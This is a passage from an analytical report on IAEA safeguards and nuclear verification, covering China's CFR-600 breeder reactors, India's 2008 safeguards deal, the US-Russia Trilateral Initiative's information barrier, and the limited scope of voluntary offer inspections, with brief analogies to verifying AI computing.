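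The Washington Times (2024) quotes the Pentagon's conclusion that China "probably will use" its breeder reactors and reprocessing plants for this purpose. It also reports an Air Force think tank's estimate that, given what the reactors could produce, China's arsenal could reach 1,270 warheads by 2030.

A rough calculation puts that estimate near the most China could achieve. Suppose that each warhead needs 4 kg of plutonium, that the first reactor has run at full power since the start of 2024, and that the second does so from the start of 2027. At 165 kg a year each, they would produce 1,485 kg by the end of 2029, enough for about 370 warheads. The existing 3 tonnes would be enough for another 750. The total of 1,120 is close to the think tank's figure, and blending could raise it. But the calculation allows no time for breakdowns, for cooling and processing the blankets, or for making the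 warheads, and it is not evidence of what China intends.

The strongest evidence about China's intentions is a Pentagon report that China described the CFR-600 as a "national defense investment project", subject to the rules for military nuclear facilities. This description casts doubt on the claim that the reactors are purely civilian. It does not prove that their plutonium will go into warheads, because a ministry might use such a label to obtain money or secrecy.

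John Plumb, then the assistant secretary of defense for space policy, made a much weaker argument when he told Congress that "breeder reactors are for plutonium, and plutonium is for weapons". Japan and Germany also tried to build large breeders, and neither had nuclear weapons. France, which did have them, is a better precedent for the American worry. Albright and colleagues recall French efforts in the 1980s to use a civilian breeder for weapons plutonium.

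### The case that they are civilian

China says the reactors are strictly civilian and part of its plan to become carbon neutral. Some independent analysts find this plausible. Sulgiye Park and Robert Rust, writing in 2024 for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American research and advocacy group, argued that American officials had taken the Russian fuel deal out of its historical context.

China probably did not conceive its fast reactor programme to supply its present nuclear weapons build-up. Its nuclear industry had planned fast reactors since the 1960s and began working with Russia on a small experimental one in 1992. The two countries negotiated the supply of highly enriched uranium for it in 1999. Almost twenty years later, American intelligence agencies found the new missile silos that prompted the larger warhead forecasts. China and Russia also made no apparent effort to hide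 the details of their agreements.

But a programme that began for one reason can later serve another, as happened at Calder Hall, and China would not need to choose a purpose for the CFR-600 before building it.

Rust and Park also argue that fast reactors are complicated and that China has more efficient ways to make weapons-grade plutonium. This is unpersuasive because China has already built the reactors, so it could get the blanket plutonium as a by-product at little extra cost. The obvious alternative is an old military reactor at Guangyuan, in Sichuan province, which might make 160 to 200 kg a year. Albright and colleagues found signs of activity there but could not tell whether the reactor was running, and judged that it would be harder to use than the new ones.

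Rust and Park agree that China's decision to end its plutonium reports deserves scrutiny, but think it may reflect a broader change in how much the government discloses. Their view is reasonable, because a government would stop reporting if it wanted to hide military use, but also if it had become more secretive in general.

The evidence gives good reason to believe that China could use the reactors for weapons and some reason to suspect that it will. None of these estimates is based on evidence that China has already taken plutonium from a reactor blanket for warheads.

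### What outsiders can see in 2026

The second CFR-600 reactor probably began trial operation in the autumn of 2026. The government had not announced this, so Zhang relied on Chinese sources to report it in November. The first reactor, which started at low power in 2023, joined the electricity grid in early 2024 and passed a week-long test at full power, also according to Chinese sources. If the second follows the same course, it could join the grid in 2027.

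Thermal images from October 2026 are consistent with a working second reactor. But the two reactors share one cooling-water outlet, so the water's temperature alone cannot show which is running. Zhang used similar clues at Jinta, where plumes above six chimneys suggested that a reprocessing plant had started. The plumes come from the boilers that supply the plant with steam, and are easiest to see in winter.

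Such methods can reveal that a plant exists and probably that it works, but not where its plutonium goes. Satellite monitoring of a large data centre would have the same limit. The centre's heat might show that the chips were busy, but not whether they were training a commercial or a military model.

Inspectors at Xiapu could learn much more by counting the blanket assemblies, putting cameras over the route by which they leave the reactor, and following them to a reprocessing plant if the IAEA had selected that plant too. Even then, China could lawfully withdraw the plutonium for warheads by notifying the IAEA. But the IAEA could inform its Board of Governors, and other governments could ask China about the recorded withdrawal.

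China could currently put a year's blanket plutonium into warheads without notifying the IAEA. If it keeps all the plutonium in civilian use, as it promises, it will have no inspection record to rebut accusations of military use.

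## India: a civil and military split negotiated for trade

India has nuclear weapons but never joined the NPT. It first tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. Its agreement with the IAEA is item-specific, covering particular facilities and material rather than the whole nuclear industry. Between 2005 and 2008 India negotiated with the United States, and then with other nuclear exporters, over which parts of that industry to open to inspection. It split the industry into inspected and uninspected parts, and could then buy foreign uranium and reactors for the inspected part. In return it gave up the freedom to withdraw a plant from inspection simply by giving notice, a freedom that all five nuclear-weapon states have kept.

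### What India wanted

India was short of uranium. According to *Separation of Civilian and Military Nuclear Facilities*, written while the split was still under discussion, some Indian heavy-water reactors had slowed down to save their natural uranium fuel. Two older reactors at Tarapur needed enriched uranium, and their Russian supply was due to run out in 2006.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, made it hard for India to buy more power stations or fuel. As Ramachandran explained in an Indian strategic studies journal, India was a non-nuclear-weapon state under the NPT's definition. The group's guidelines therefore required India to accept comprehensive safeguards before a member could sell it either one, which would have meant opening its weapons programme to inspectors.

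On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed on steps to allow nuclear trade with India. Bush would ask Congress to change American law and other governments to change the export rules. Singh would separate India's civilian facilities from its military ones and place the civilian ones under safeguards. The Government of India's *India's final Nuclear Separation Plan* (2006) records that both sides agreed the purpose was "not to constrain India's strategic programme", meaning its nuclear weapons.

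### Which reactors went on which side

Singh presented the plan to parliament in March 2006. That version, the Ministry of External Affairs' *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), gave the number of reactors India would open to inspection but did not name them all. The final plan in May named fourteen of the 22 power reactors running or under construction, with a date for each.

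| Reactors | Number | Position under the plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tarapur 1–2, Rajasthan 1–2 | 4 | Inspected already |
| Kudankulam 1–2, which Russia was helping to build | 2 | Inspected |
| Rajasthan 3–6, Kakrapar 1–2, Narora 1–2 | 8 | Inspected, in stages up to 2014 |
| Kaiga 1–4, Tarapur 3–4, Madras 1–2 | 8 | Not inspected |

The Congressional Research Service, which advises the U.S. Congress, credited the plan with bringing only eight more reactors under inspection, all small. Together they can generate 1,760 megawatts, less than the 2,000 megawatts of the two Kudankulam reactors. The Indian government's calculation that the inspected share of generating capacity would rise from 19 to 65 per cent overstates what the deal achieved.

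India decided for itself what counted as civilian. Its main test was whether inspections would harm national security, and it also excluded any civilian plant inside a "larger hub of strategic significance". The second rule probably explains the exclusion of the Madras reactors, which share the Kalpakkam site with India's fast breeder reactors. The rule is harder to apply to Tarapur, where two reactors are open to inspectors and two are not. India's plan does not include reasons for individual reactors.

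The government argued that separating civil from military facilities was harder for India than for the five nuclear-weapon states, because India's weapons programme had grown out of research on nuclear power. Supplying electricity to the grid therefore did not make a reactor civilian. Britain, too, had not treated Calder Hall as civilian just because it supplied the grid.

The plan also left some civilian facilities uninspected. India classed three heavy-water plants and nine research institutions as civilian but considered safeguards irrelevant to them. The Belfer Center's *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs* concludes that the plan divided the industry into inspected civilian, uninspected civilian, and military parts, and that outsiders cannot see clearly how they overlap.

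India offered to accept safeguards at its Tarapur reprocessing plant only in "campaign" mode, meaning during processing runs that include safeguarded fuel. Once that material has left, the plant can return to uninspected work.

### The exporters' exemption

The IAEA's Board of Governors approved India's safeguards agreement on 1 August 2008. In September the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the requirement for comprehensive safeguards. The group's members could then sell India nuclear goods for peaceful use in inspected civilian facilities, although they continued to restrict especially sensitive exports.

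The exemption let India buy from the group's members but did not make India a member. According to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, as of 2025 the members still had not agreed to admit it. China objects that the group has never admitted a country outside the NPT.

### A listed reactor stays listed

The IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (INFCIRC/754, 2009) took effect on 11 May 2009. India alone decides whether to list a facility, but the IAEA undertakes to apply safeguards at every facility India lists. In the nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA chooses only a few plants from the list.

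India promises not to use anything under the agreement for nuclear weapons or "any other military purpose". Safeguards also follow the material. Plutonium produced in a listed reactor stays under safeguards, and so does any plutonium that India later makes by using it. Before moving safeguarded material to an unlisted plant, India must notify the IAEA and wait until inspectors have made arrangements there. The plant is then under safeguards while it handles the material.

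Under paragraph 32, safeguards on a listed facility end only after India and the IAEA jointly determine that it is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity. India therefore cannot remove a working reactor from safeguards on its own. The agreement lasts until safeguards have ended on every item, or until both sides agree to terminate it.

India can exchange safeguarded material for other material, but only if the IAEA agrees and the replacement is at least as good. For example, to remove 10 kg of plutonium containing 9 kg of fissile isotopes, India would need to supply a replacement with at least 9 kg of fissile isotopes at a similar or higher concentration. It could not substitute a larger quantity of poorer plutonium. This rule prevents the kind of exchange that the British promise about "net transfer" left open.

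In 2018 a member of parliament asked how India could leave international safeguards "in the national interest". The minister replied that the agreement had "adequate provisions for termination of IAEA Safeguards for a nuclear facility", according to the Department of Atomic Energy's *Nuclear Facilities Under IAEA Safeguards* (2018). Those provisions would apply to a reactor at the end of its life rather than one the government wanted for weapons.

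If India broke the agreement, the Board could report it to the Security Council, where India has no veto. Exporters could also stop selling fuel to India, which would probably hurt more.

India accepted stricter terms than the nuclear-weapon states because it needed foreign fuel and reactors, which exporters could refuse to sell.

### What "corrective measures" might mean

The preamble makes the permanence of the safeguards less certain. It says that India "may take corrective measures to ensure uninterrupted operation of its civilian nuclear reactors" if foreign fuel supplies are disrupted. The agreement does not define "corrective measures", and the phrase does not appear in the operative paragraphs.

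The phrase could just mean finding other fuel. The separation plan records American promises to support an Indian fuel reserve and, if supplies failed, to bring together friendly suppliers such as Russia, France and Britain. India could also load its own uranium into an inspected reactor. None of these steps would conflict with safeguards.

More troublingly, if foreign fuel supplies stopped, India might argue that its promise of safeguards no longer held and claim a right to remove the reactor from inspection. It could point out that the preamble calls access to foreign fuel "an essential basis" of its consent, and that the separation plan promised safeguards "in perpetuity" only after setting out the American assurances about fuel.

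The preamble gives India only a weak argument for removing a facility from safeguards if its fuel supply is interrupted. Paragraph 32 sets the conditions for releasing a facility, and an interruption in the fuel supply is not one of them. A preamble can help to interpret a treaty but does not normally create a separate right to escape its terms. *India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Fact Sheet* (Chellaney, 2008) noted that, apart from the preamble and one general principle, the text largely followed the IAEA's agreements with states without nuclear weapons.

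A dispute would still be awkward because INFCIRC/754, unlike the American agreement, does not provide for arbitration. India and the IAEA would have to negotiate, and India could take the question to the Board. Exporters might also have stopped the fuel to punish India, perhaps for another nuclear test, and India could then cite the cutoff as its reason for taking corrective measures.

### What is under inspection now

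India has largely kept to its timetable for reactors. The IAEA's *Addition to the List of Facilities Subject to Safeguards Under the Agreement* (2020) shows that India had listed all fourteen by December 2014. Rajasthan 5 and 6 were listed one to two years late, because the agreement was not yet in force on their promised dates, but the two Kakrapar reactors were listed early. India then listed six more reactors, bringing the total to 20. The 2020 list also contains seven fuel plants and two stores, but not the used-fuel storage pool in Rajasthan that India had promised to make available by 2009.

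The IAEA's figures look smaller. For 2024 it reported 11 power reactors, three fuel plants and two stores under safeguards in India, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace. The IAEA most likely counts neighbouring units as one facility. The 20 reactors form ten pairs, and six of the seven fuel plants are parts of one complex in Hyderabad. In January 2023 the IAEA published the latest addition to its *Agreement Between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, and that addition may account for the eleventh reactor in its count.

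Hiroshima for Peace gives the same totals for the end of 2022, so the count did not change over the next two years. The main recent change is at Tarapur. World Nuclear News' *World's oldest operating nuclear units back on India's grid* (2026) reported in June that the two oldest reactors there had returned to service after refurbishment. Both have been on the list since 2009.

The IAEA concluded that everything under safeguards in India in 2024 remained in peaceful activities. This finding is firmer than the one for the nuclear-weapon states, which allows for lawful withdrawals, but it covers only the inspected half of India's industry. India's additional protocol, in force since 2014, gives inspectors no complementary access, so they cannot use it to visit the other half.

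### Imported uranium can free domestic uranium

The main objection to the deal is that it could help India make weapons even if India obeyed every rule. India can use imported uranium only in inspected facilities. But inspected reactors that run on imported uranium need less Indian uranium, and India can use what it saves wherever it likes.

Suppose a country mines 400 tonnes of uranium a year, and its inspected reactors need 250 tonnes. It then starts importing all the fuel for those reactors.

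| Use of domestic uranium (tonnes a year) | Before imports | With imports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspected power reactors | 250 | 0 |
| Uninspected power reactors | 120 | 120 |
| Available for weapons | 30 | 280 |
| Total mined | 400 | 400 |

Inspectors would find all 250 imported tonnes in the right reactors, but the country would have 250 more tonnes of uranium available for weapons. A reactor run to produce weapons-grade plutonium makes a little under 1 kg from each tonne of natural uranium, so the extra uranium could provide more than 200 kg of plutonium, or over 25 significant quantities. The country would also need enough uninspected reactors to irradiate the uranium and a plant to separate the plutonium.

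The same substitution could happen with compute. If exporters sold AI chips to a country only for use in inspected commercial data centres, the country could move its domestically made chips to military ones.

According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), under the existing legal standard only comprehensive safeguards could assure exporters that their trade would not improve India's ability to make weapons. The Bush administration was asking Congress to accept less. American non-proliferation experts also argued that the types of facility inspected mattered as well as the number, because some are much more useful for weapons than others.

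Defenders of the deal answered that the weapons programme would continue with or without it. The Arms Control Association's *Bush, Singh Advance Nuclear Deal* quotes the American negotiator Nicholas Burns, who said the agreement would "not have an impact on that strategic program" and expected most of the industry's growth to be civilian. The U.S. Department of State (2006) stressed that most of India's power reactors would come under inspection, along with every future reactor India classed as civilian.

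Whether Burns was right depends on which users were short of uranium before the deal. If the government in the example wanted only 30 tonnes for weapons and already had them, it could leave the extra 250 tonnes in the ground. The slowdown of India's power reactors suggests that they were short of uranium, which supports the defenders. But it also means that any uranium India diverted to weapons would have left less for electricity. Imports reduced that loss, so the deal made a larger arsenal easier to build, whether or not India chose to build one.

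### The breeder at Kalpakkam

India also has a route to weapons-grade plutonium that depends much less on fresh uranium. Its Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam can make plutonium in a blanket around its core, as China's CFR-600s can. The 2006 plan left the reactor outside safeguards because, India said, breeder technology was still at the research stage. India promised to put future civilian breeders under safeguards but kept the sole right to decide which ones were civilian.

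To keep the reactor outside safeguards, India cannot fuel it with safeguarded plutonium, because inspectors would follow that plutonium into the reactor. Used fuel from the eight uninspected power reactors is an obvious alternative source, which may help explain why India kept so many reactors closed to inspectors.

Construction of the Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor began in 2004, and India had planned to start it in 2010. The reactor achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction on 6 April 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau's *A New Chapter in India's Nuclear Journey* (2026), a government publication. This is an early step in starting a reactor, well short of full power. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026) puts the estimated cost at 8,181 crore rupees (81.81 billion rupees), more than twice the original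 figure.

The reactor is designed to generate 500 megawatts. If its blanket output were in proportion to the estimates for the 600-megawatt Chinese reactors, it could produce roughly 110 to 140 kg of plutonium a year, or about 14 to 17 significant quantities. This estimate of capacity is rough because the designs differ, and it is not evidence of what India intends.

South Asian Voices (2026) reports that Pakistani analysts worry about the lack of transparency, and that India's new missiles and growing nuclear infrastructure add to their concern. India may want the plutonium only to fuel more breeder reactors, as set out in its long-term energy plan. But because the reactor is closed to inspectors, India cannot use IAEA findings to reassure Pakistan.

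The plant that will reprocess the breeder's used fuel is also late. India first planned to have it ready in 2014 and now expects to commission it in December 2029. India may still be able to recover plutonium from the blanket earlier at its other reprocessing plants.

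## Former weapons material: inspecting without revealing secrets

India and the five nuclear-weapon states keep inspectors away from their weapons. But after the Cold War, the United States and Russia had far more weapons material than they needed. Between 1996 and 2002 they worked with the IAEA on a way to put the surplus under permanent inspection without revealing how their warheads were made. The work led to an instrument that could test a secret object and show only whether it passed. American and Russian laboratories built a working prototype, but neither government has used it to submit material to the IAEA.

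### American surplus under the voluntary offer

In 1993 the United States placed under IAEA inspection two tonnes of plutonium and ten tonnes of highly enriched uranium that it had declared surplus to its weapons needs. It did this through its ordinary voluntary offer agreement and paid for the inspections itself. None of the material was in a secret form, so inspectors could use their usual instruments. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA office for the later work with Russia, points out in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the United States could have withdrawn all of it from inspection at will.

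The plutonium now under inspection is in the K-Area store at the Savannah River Site. According to Savannah River Site's *K Area Complex*, the store occupies the building of the last American reactor to make material for weapons, which shut down in 1992. The government began talks with the IAEA in 2002 about setting aside part of the building for inspected plutonium. *How To Maintain Effective IAEA Safeguards While Reducing Facility Impact* (Hasty, Butler and colleagues, 2020) reports that another 1.8 tonnes followed the first tonne.

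The IAEA was inspecting 2.8 tonnes of plutonium, or 350 significant quantities. That was about a quarter of the store's surplus plutonium, which an Energy Department fact sheet obtained by SRS Watch put at 11.5 tonnes in 2020. *Declarations, Verification, and Disposition Tracking* (Allender, Maxted and Gardner, 2024) gives the national surplus as at least 61.9 tonnes, so the IAEA was inspecting less than 5 per cent of it.

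Inspectors check the stock once a year and also make interim visits. At the annual check they choose about a dozen drums and measure the gamma rays and neutrons coming from them. The gamma rays reveal the mix of isotopes, and the neutrons help show how much plutonium is inside. Between visits they rely on more than 250 electronic seals that report remotely if anyone disturbs the drums.

Workers at the store have to dig the chosen drums out of stacks, and each trip exposes them to radiation. Staff routinely came close to the site's yearly dose limit months before the year ended, according to Hasty and colleagues, who proposed that the IAEA measure eight drums in 2020 and four a year after that. They calculated that by 2024 this would still give 99 per cent confidence of having found a defective drum if 3 per cent were defective.

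A single year's sample could not give that confidence. If 3 per cent of the drums in a large store were defective, a random sample of twelve would include at least one of them about 31 per cent of the time, and a sample of four about 11 per cent of the time. The 99 per cent figure only makes sense if the IAEA combines its samples over many years. It can do so only if the seals show that nobody has touched the drums since, so most of the assurance at K-Area comes from the seals.

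It is unclear whether K-Area, the only American site the IAEA was inspecting in 2020, is still selected for inspection in 2026. The IAEA's 2024 findings for all five nuclear-weapon states suggest that it was still inspecting something in the United States, most likely K-Area.

In NNSA's *Record of Decision for the Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2024), the government chose to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium rather than turn it into reactor fuel. Workers at Savannah River mix it with other material and send it to an underground repository in New Mexico. By late December 2024 they had diluted more than a tonne, according to Dawkins (2025), in *SRNS Spring 2025 Update*, and by March 2025 they had made nine of thirty planned shipments. The whole programme could cover up to 40 tonnes. Allender and colleagues say NNSA wants as much IAEA monitoring of the work as possible, but stopping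 for inspectors gets harder as the amount of dilution increases.

### A promise not to take material back

Much of the surplus was still in the form of weapon components. An IAEA inspector who measured one in the usual way would learn its mass and isotopic composition, and perhaps its shape. The United States and Russia wanted to keep this information from each other. They also had a legal reason to keep it from the IAEA, because Article I of the NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping other countries make nuclear weapons, and inspectors come from many countries.

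Russian officials raised the idea of joint work with Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, in 1996. That September the American energy secretary and the Russian atomic energy minister agreed with him to begin what became known as the Trilateral Initiative.

The participants had to decide how much inspectors should try to prove. Checking only plutonium in non-secret forms would have been easy, but would have left out the weapon components. Proving that an object was a particular model of warhead would have required a genuine warhead for comparison, and some way to know that it was genuine. Shea explains that the participants chose a middle option, in which inspectors would accept secret objects and confirm that they contained weapons-grade plutonium, without trying to establish that the objects came from a warhead.

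A government could therefore have submitted plutonium that had never been in a weapon. This hardly mattered for the initiative's purpose, since locking away any weapons-grade plutonium for good keeps it out of warheads. But the inspections could not have shown how many warheads a country had dismantled.

The model agreement came from the same standard text as the voluntary offers, but it would not have let a state withdraw material it had submitted (Mayhew 2021, *Verification Is Possible*). Monitoring would have continued indefinitely unless the material was used up, or diluted until it was of no further use for any nuclear activity. A state could also have moved material to another country or another IAEA arrangement if inspection continued there. Each state would still have chosen what to submit and when.

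The voluntary offer allows the United States to take plutonium out of K-Area for use in warheads. Under the model agreement, this would have been a violation that the IAEA could have reported, even if an American or Russian veto blocked any penalty.

The working group also gave up the standard of one bomb's worth of material. A country that already has thousands of warheads gains little from another 8 kg of plutonium. Shea says the group instead assumed that losing about 1 per cent of the monitored stock could matter strategically, though nobody formally adopted the figure. For a stock of 34 tonnes, that would be 340 kg, or more than 42 significant quantities.

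### Inside an information barrier

The group looked for an instrument too crude to pick up any secrets but found none suitable. It decided instead to use sensitive instruments and hide their readings behind an "information barrier", which turns a secret measurement into a pass or fail result.

An inspector would first check the identity tag and seal on a container, then watch the operator place it in a shielded box. Inside, a detector would test for gamma rays at the energies plutonium emits. Plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 emit gamma rays of slightly different energies, so the detector could also measure the ratio of the two isotopes. A second detector would count neutrons. Plutonium-240 atoms sometimes split on their own and release several neutrons almost at once, and the rate of these bursts shows how much plutonium-240 is present.

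A computer in the box would combine the two results. Suppose the neutron detector measures 0.24 kg of plutonium-240, and the gamma-ray detector measures 0.06 atoms of plutonium-240 for each atom of plutonium-239. Atoms of the two isotopes weigh almost the same, so the object holds 0.24 ÷ 0.06 = 4 kg of plutonium-239 and, ignoring traces of other isotopes, 4.24 kg of plutonium in all. The computer would compare these figures with limits that both sides know. The mass limit would vary by site, and in this example it is 2 kg.

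| Test | Secret result inside the box | Agreed limit | What the inspector sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is plutonium present? | Yes | Must be present | Green light |
| Is it weapons grade? | Ratio of 0.06 | 0.1 or less | Green light |
| Is there enough of it? | 4.24 kg | At least 2 kg | Green light |

The inspector learns that the container holds at least 2 kg of weapons-grade plutonium, but not the actual amount, 4.24 kg. This rules out ordinary material accountancy, because the measured amount isn't revealed to anyone. If someone secretly removed 2 kg, the remaining 2.24 kg would still pass. Only an intact seal could show that nothing had gone missing since the first measurement.

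If an object had failed the test, the inspector would have learned very little. In a chapter of *Addressing Disparities in a Non-Discriminatory Fissile Material Treaty* (2023), published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Shea writes that the IAEA could only have refused to accept the object. In a state without nuclear weapons, a failed test leads to closer measurements, with no limit on what inspectors may find out.

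The surplus would eventually have to be turned into fuel or waste, and the group planned to treat the conversion plant as a much larger sealed box. Inspectors would check the secret objects going in and measure the ordinary material coming out. Once a year they would go inside, under restrictions, to make sure no plutonium was piling up and there were no hidden exits.

Operators would also disguise the composition of the weapons plutonium by adding up to 12 per cent of its weight in civilian plutonium. Inspectors could not be allowed to know the composition of the civilian plutonium. If they knew that 12 kg of it had contained 2.88 kg of plutonium-240, and measured 8.88 kg of plutonium-240 in the final mixture, they could subtract to find that 100 kg of weapons plutonium had contained 6 kg.

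### Why either side should believe the lights

The government being inspected has to be sure that the box leaks no secrets, and the inspectors have to be sure that its lights are accurate, since a box that always shows green would look the same from outside.

Each side's checks on the inspection equipment made the other side trust it less. Russian participants explained that their security service would have to examine any equipment the IAEA brought in, which could take 18 months. If the service rejected an item, it would not give a reason and would probably keep the item. If the service approved an item, the IAEA could not examine it again without cancelling the approval, so the IAEA could no longer be certain that nobody had altered it.

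The three parties' solution was to build all the equipment together. Their experts would agree on detailed drawings, use processors that could do only the required calculations, and watch every stage of manufacture. The IAEA and the host country would then each pick parts and complete systems at random to test on their own. Approved equipment would stay in a secure room at the site, and the IAEA could later choose items to take away and examine.

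Random choice makes cheating risky. If the parties build ten identical boxes and the host secretly rigs five, inspectors who pick three at random to take apart will miss all the rigged ones only one time in twelve. If the host rigs just one, they will miss it seven times in ten, but that box could falsify only a small share of the measurements. The method works only if a thorough examination would reveal the rigging, and random choice doesn't help against a flaw in the shared design, because all ten boxes would have it.

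American designers also protected the host against tampering by the inspectors. MacArthur (1999) describes a design in which the detectors and computer draw their power through a "security watchdog" that can cut it off. This version tested six properties, including the plutonium's age and symmetry. A later version (MacArthur 2001) had four tests, including one for whether the plutonium was in metal form.

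### What the demonstrations showed

American experts showed a device of this kind to Russian specialists and used it on a secret plutonium object. *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts* says that this took place in August 2001 and was meant to establish the object's properties without releasing sensitive information. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* says that Russian visitors picked a sample of plutonium oxide to be measured again, to see whether the device gave consistent results. The hosts then showed that the device shut down when someone tried to breach the barrier.

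The device meant for actual use in Russia took longer. American and Russian scientists kept working on it after the Trilateral Initiative ended and demonstrated a prototype at Sarov, a Russian weapons laboratory, in June 2009. Mayhew reports that tests continued into 2010 and satisfied Russian security officials.

This is good evidence that the host's half of the problem can be solved. Two rival nuclear powers agreed on which facts about a secret object they could reveal, and the more suspicious of the two security services accepted a machine that revealed only those facts. Governments might accept a similar machine for military AI computing if it could confirm an agreed fact about the chips without revealing what the chips are computing.

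The evidence that the method would satisfy inspectors is weaker. The IAEA never completed its own checks of the prototype, so no independent inspectorate has said it would trust the red and green lights. *The Attribute Measurement Technique* concedes that the lights add to an inspector's confidence, but not greatly. The work also covered only plutonium. Highly enriched uranium is harder to measure from outside because it gives off far fewer neutrons by itself.

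### Why nobody put it into force

In September 2002 the American energy secretary, the Russian minister and the IAEA's director general declared the Trilateral Initiative a success and ended it. Their joint working group had reported finding no technical obstacle to inspections and said that each country could now negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA, but neither country did. The three leaders also told their experts to begin discussing further cooperation without delay, but those discussions never took place.

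Shea writes that the United States and Russia were close to accepting the model agreement by November 2001, but that the new Bush and Putin administrations stopped the process. The NPT's members had endorsed the initiative in 2000 as part of a list of thirteen disarmament steps, which the Bush administration did not support. Shea also thinks that a separate American-Russian agreement, signed in 2000, had already drawn political attention away from the initiative. Under that agreement, each country was to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium.

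The United States and Russia also disagreed about what each would submit for inspection. The United States was ready to submit whole plutonium components from warheads. Russia decided to melt its components into 2 kg balls first, although it still treated their isotopic composition as secret. American officials thought they would be giving up more than they received. Russia was also waiting for foreign money to dispose of its plutonium, and other governments never pledged the full two billion dollars it had asked for.

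Mayhew agrees that political will was the main problem but thinks that more work remained than Shea suggests. The parties had not settled how to authenticate the equipment, who would pay (by one unofficial estimate, $10 million a year), or when plutonium would count as beyond recovery. In the parallel talks about the 34 tonnes, Russian experts argued that mixing plutonium with highly radioactive waste was too easy to undo. American experts replied that nobody would bother, since the United States had other plutonium in storage that was much easier to use.

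Mayhew is right that the equipment was not ready. The working group recommended more work on authentication, and the prototype was not ready for demonstration until seven years later. But unfinished equipment cannot explain why neither government signed anything. The plutonium at K-Area needs no information barrier, because inspectors already measure it with ordinary instruments. The United States said it intended to move this plutonium to the new kind of agreement once one existed. It could have negotiated such an agreement and given up its right to withdraw the plutonium without waiting for Russia or new equipment, but it kept that right.

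Mayhew notes that the governments set up the initiative as a feasibility study, with no target for how much material either would submit. That probably made it easier for them to fund, but it also let them stop in 2002 without breaking a promise.

### Later work, up to 2026

*The IAEA and Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (Chalmers, 2015) describes later joint research by Britain and Norway on how inspectors might verify disarmament. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so Britain had to find ways to involve it without revealing anything the NPT forbids it to share. The United States and Britain tested another information barrier in 2013 and 2014. According to *Fission Meter Information Barrier Attribute Measurement System*, it was quick to set up, combined an existing model of neutron counter with custom software, and showed only whether the mass of plutonium was above or below a limit.

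Other researchers have tried to avoid recording the secret at all. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed that inspectors fire neutrons at an object and compare the pattern that comes through with the pattern from a genuine warhead. The host first loads each detector with enough counts that a genuine warhead would bring them all to the same total. If a warhead would add 300 counts at one detector and 450 at another, the host starts them at 700 and 550, and both end near 1,000. A genuine warhead therefore produces a flat result, which contains no information about its design, while a fake produces uneven totals.

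Inspectors would no longer have to trust a computer to hide what it had measured. But they would need to know that the warhead used for comparison was real, a problem the Trilateral Initiative chose to avoid. In his UNIDIR chapter, Shea judged that neither this method nor the older barrier was ready for immediate use, and that nuclear-armed states would first have to test both rigorously.

Patton and Glaser (2019), in *Deferred verification*, discuss a way to avoid inspecting weapons at all. A state divides its nuclear programme into an open part and a closed part, which includes the weapons complex, and inspectors stay out of the closed part. They put off checking its contents until material moves into the open part. This resembles the voluntary offers, except that the state would eventually have to account for the closed part. Until then, other governments would rely on the state's own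 figure for how much material the closed part holds.

None of this has led to inspections of secret weapons material. Russia suspended the agreement on the 34 tonnes in 2016, citing unfriendly American actions. Mayhew wrote in 2021 that the two countries still officially discussed arms control only in the commission set up under New START, their treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace reports that their dialogue stalled throughout 2025 and that New START expired in February 2026.

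## What the offers achieved and what they left unproved

By the end of 2019 the five nuclear-weapon states had 400 facilities on their eligible lists, and the IAEA had selected eleven of them. The IAEA does not publish the number of inspections it makes in these states, according to Hiroshima for Peace, but it gives its board the number in restricted reports. The blog Arms Control Law posted one of them, *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020). By 2023 the IAEA had ten facilities under safeguards in the five states, according to its *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024).

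The table compares the five arrangements. The eligible facilities are those that were eligible in 2019, and the selected ones come from a more recent Hiroshima for Peace list, which also totals ten facilities.

| State | Offered for inspection | Eligible | Selected | To withdraw material | Publishes withdrawals | Extra visits under the additional protocol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
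| United States | Civil facilities without direct national security significance | 273 | 1 | Notice | None known | Yes, except on national security grounds |
| United Kingdom | All civil material, except for national security reasons | 61 | 3 | Notice and a national security reason | Every year | Some |
| France | Material it designates | 17 | 3 | Notice | None known | Some |
| Russia | "Some" civil facilities | 23 | 1 | Notice | None known | Probably none |
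| China | "Some" civil facilities | 26 | 2 | Notice | None known | None |

Offering many facilities did not lead to many inspections. In 2019 the IAEA carried out four inspections in the United States, which had offered 273 facilities, and 23 in France, which had offered 17. It carried out 43 in Britain, more than in the other four nuclear-weapon states combined.

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities worldwide, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. The ten selected facilities are less than 1 per cent of those sites, but that share understates the scale of the inspections. The ten include some of the world's largest plutonium stores, while many of the other locations are laboratories or hospitals with very little nuclear material. At the end of 2019 the selected facilities held 10,941 significant quantities of plutonium outside used fuel, or about 87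 tonnes.

### What the additional protocols add

The IAEA uses the additional protocols in the five nuclear-weapon states mainly to learn about other countries, because these five may lawfully have undeclared material.

China's protocol took effect in 2002, France's in 2004, Russia's in 2007 and the American one in 2009. Britain's current protocol dates from the end of 2020 and replaced one from 2004. The American protocol follows the IAEA's standard text most closely, though the government can keep inspectors away from anything of direct national security significance. China's protocol does not provide for extra visits. Russia's is probably similar, since Russia sent only nine declarations under it in 2019, the fewest of the five states.

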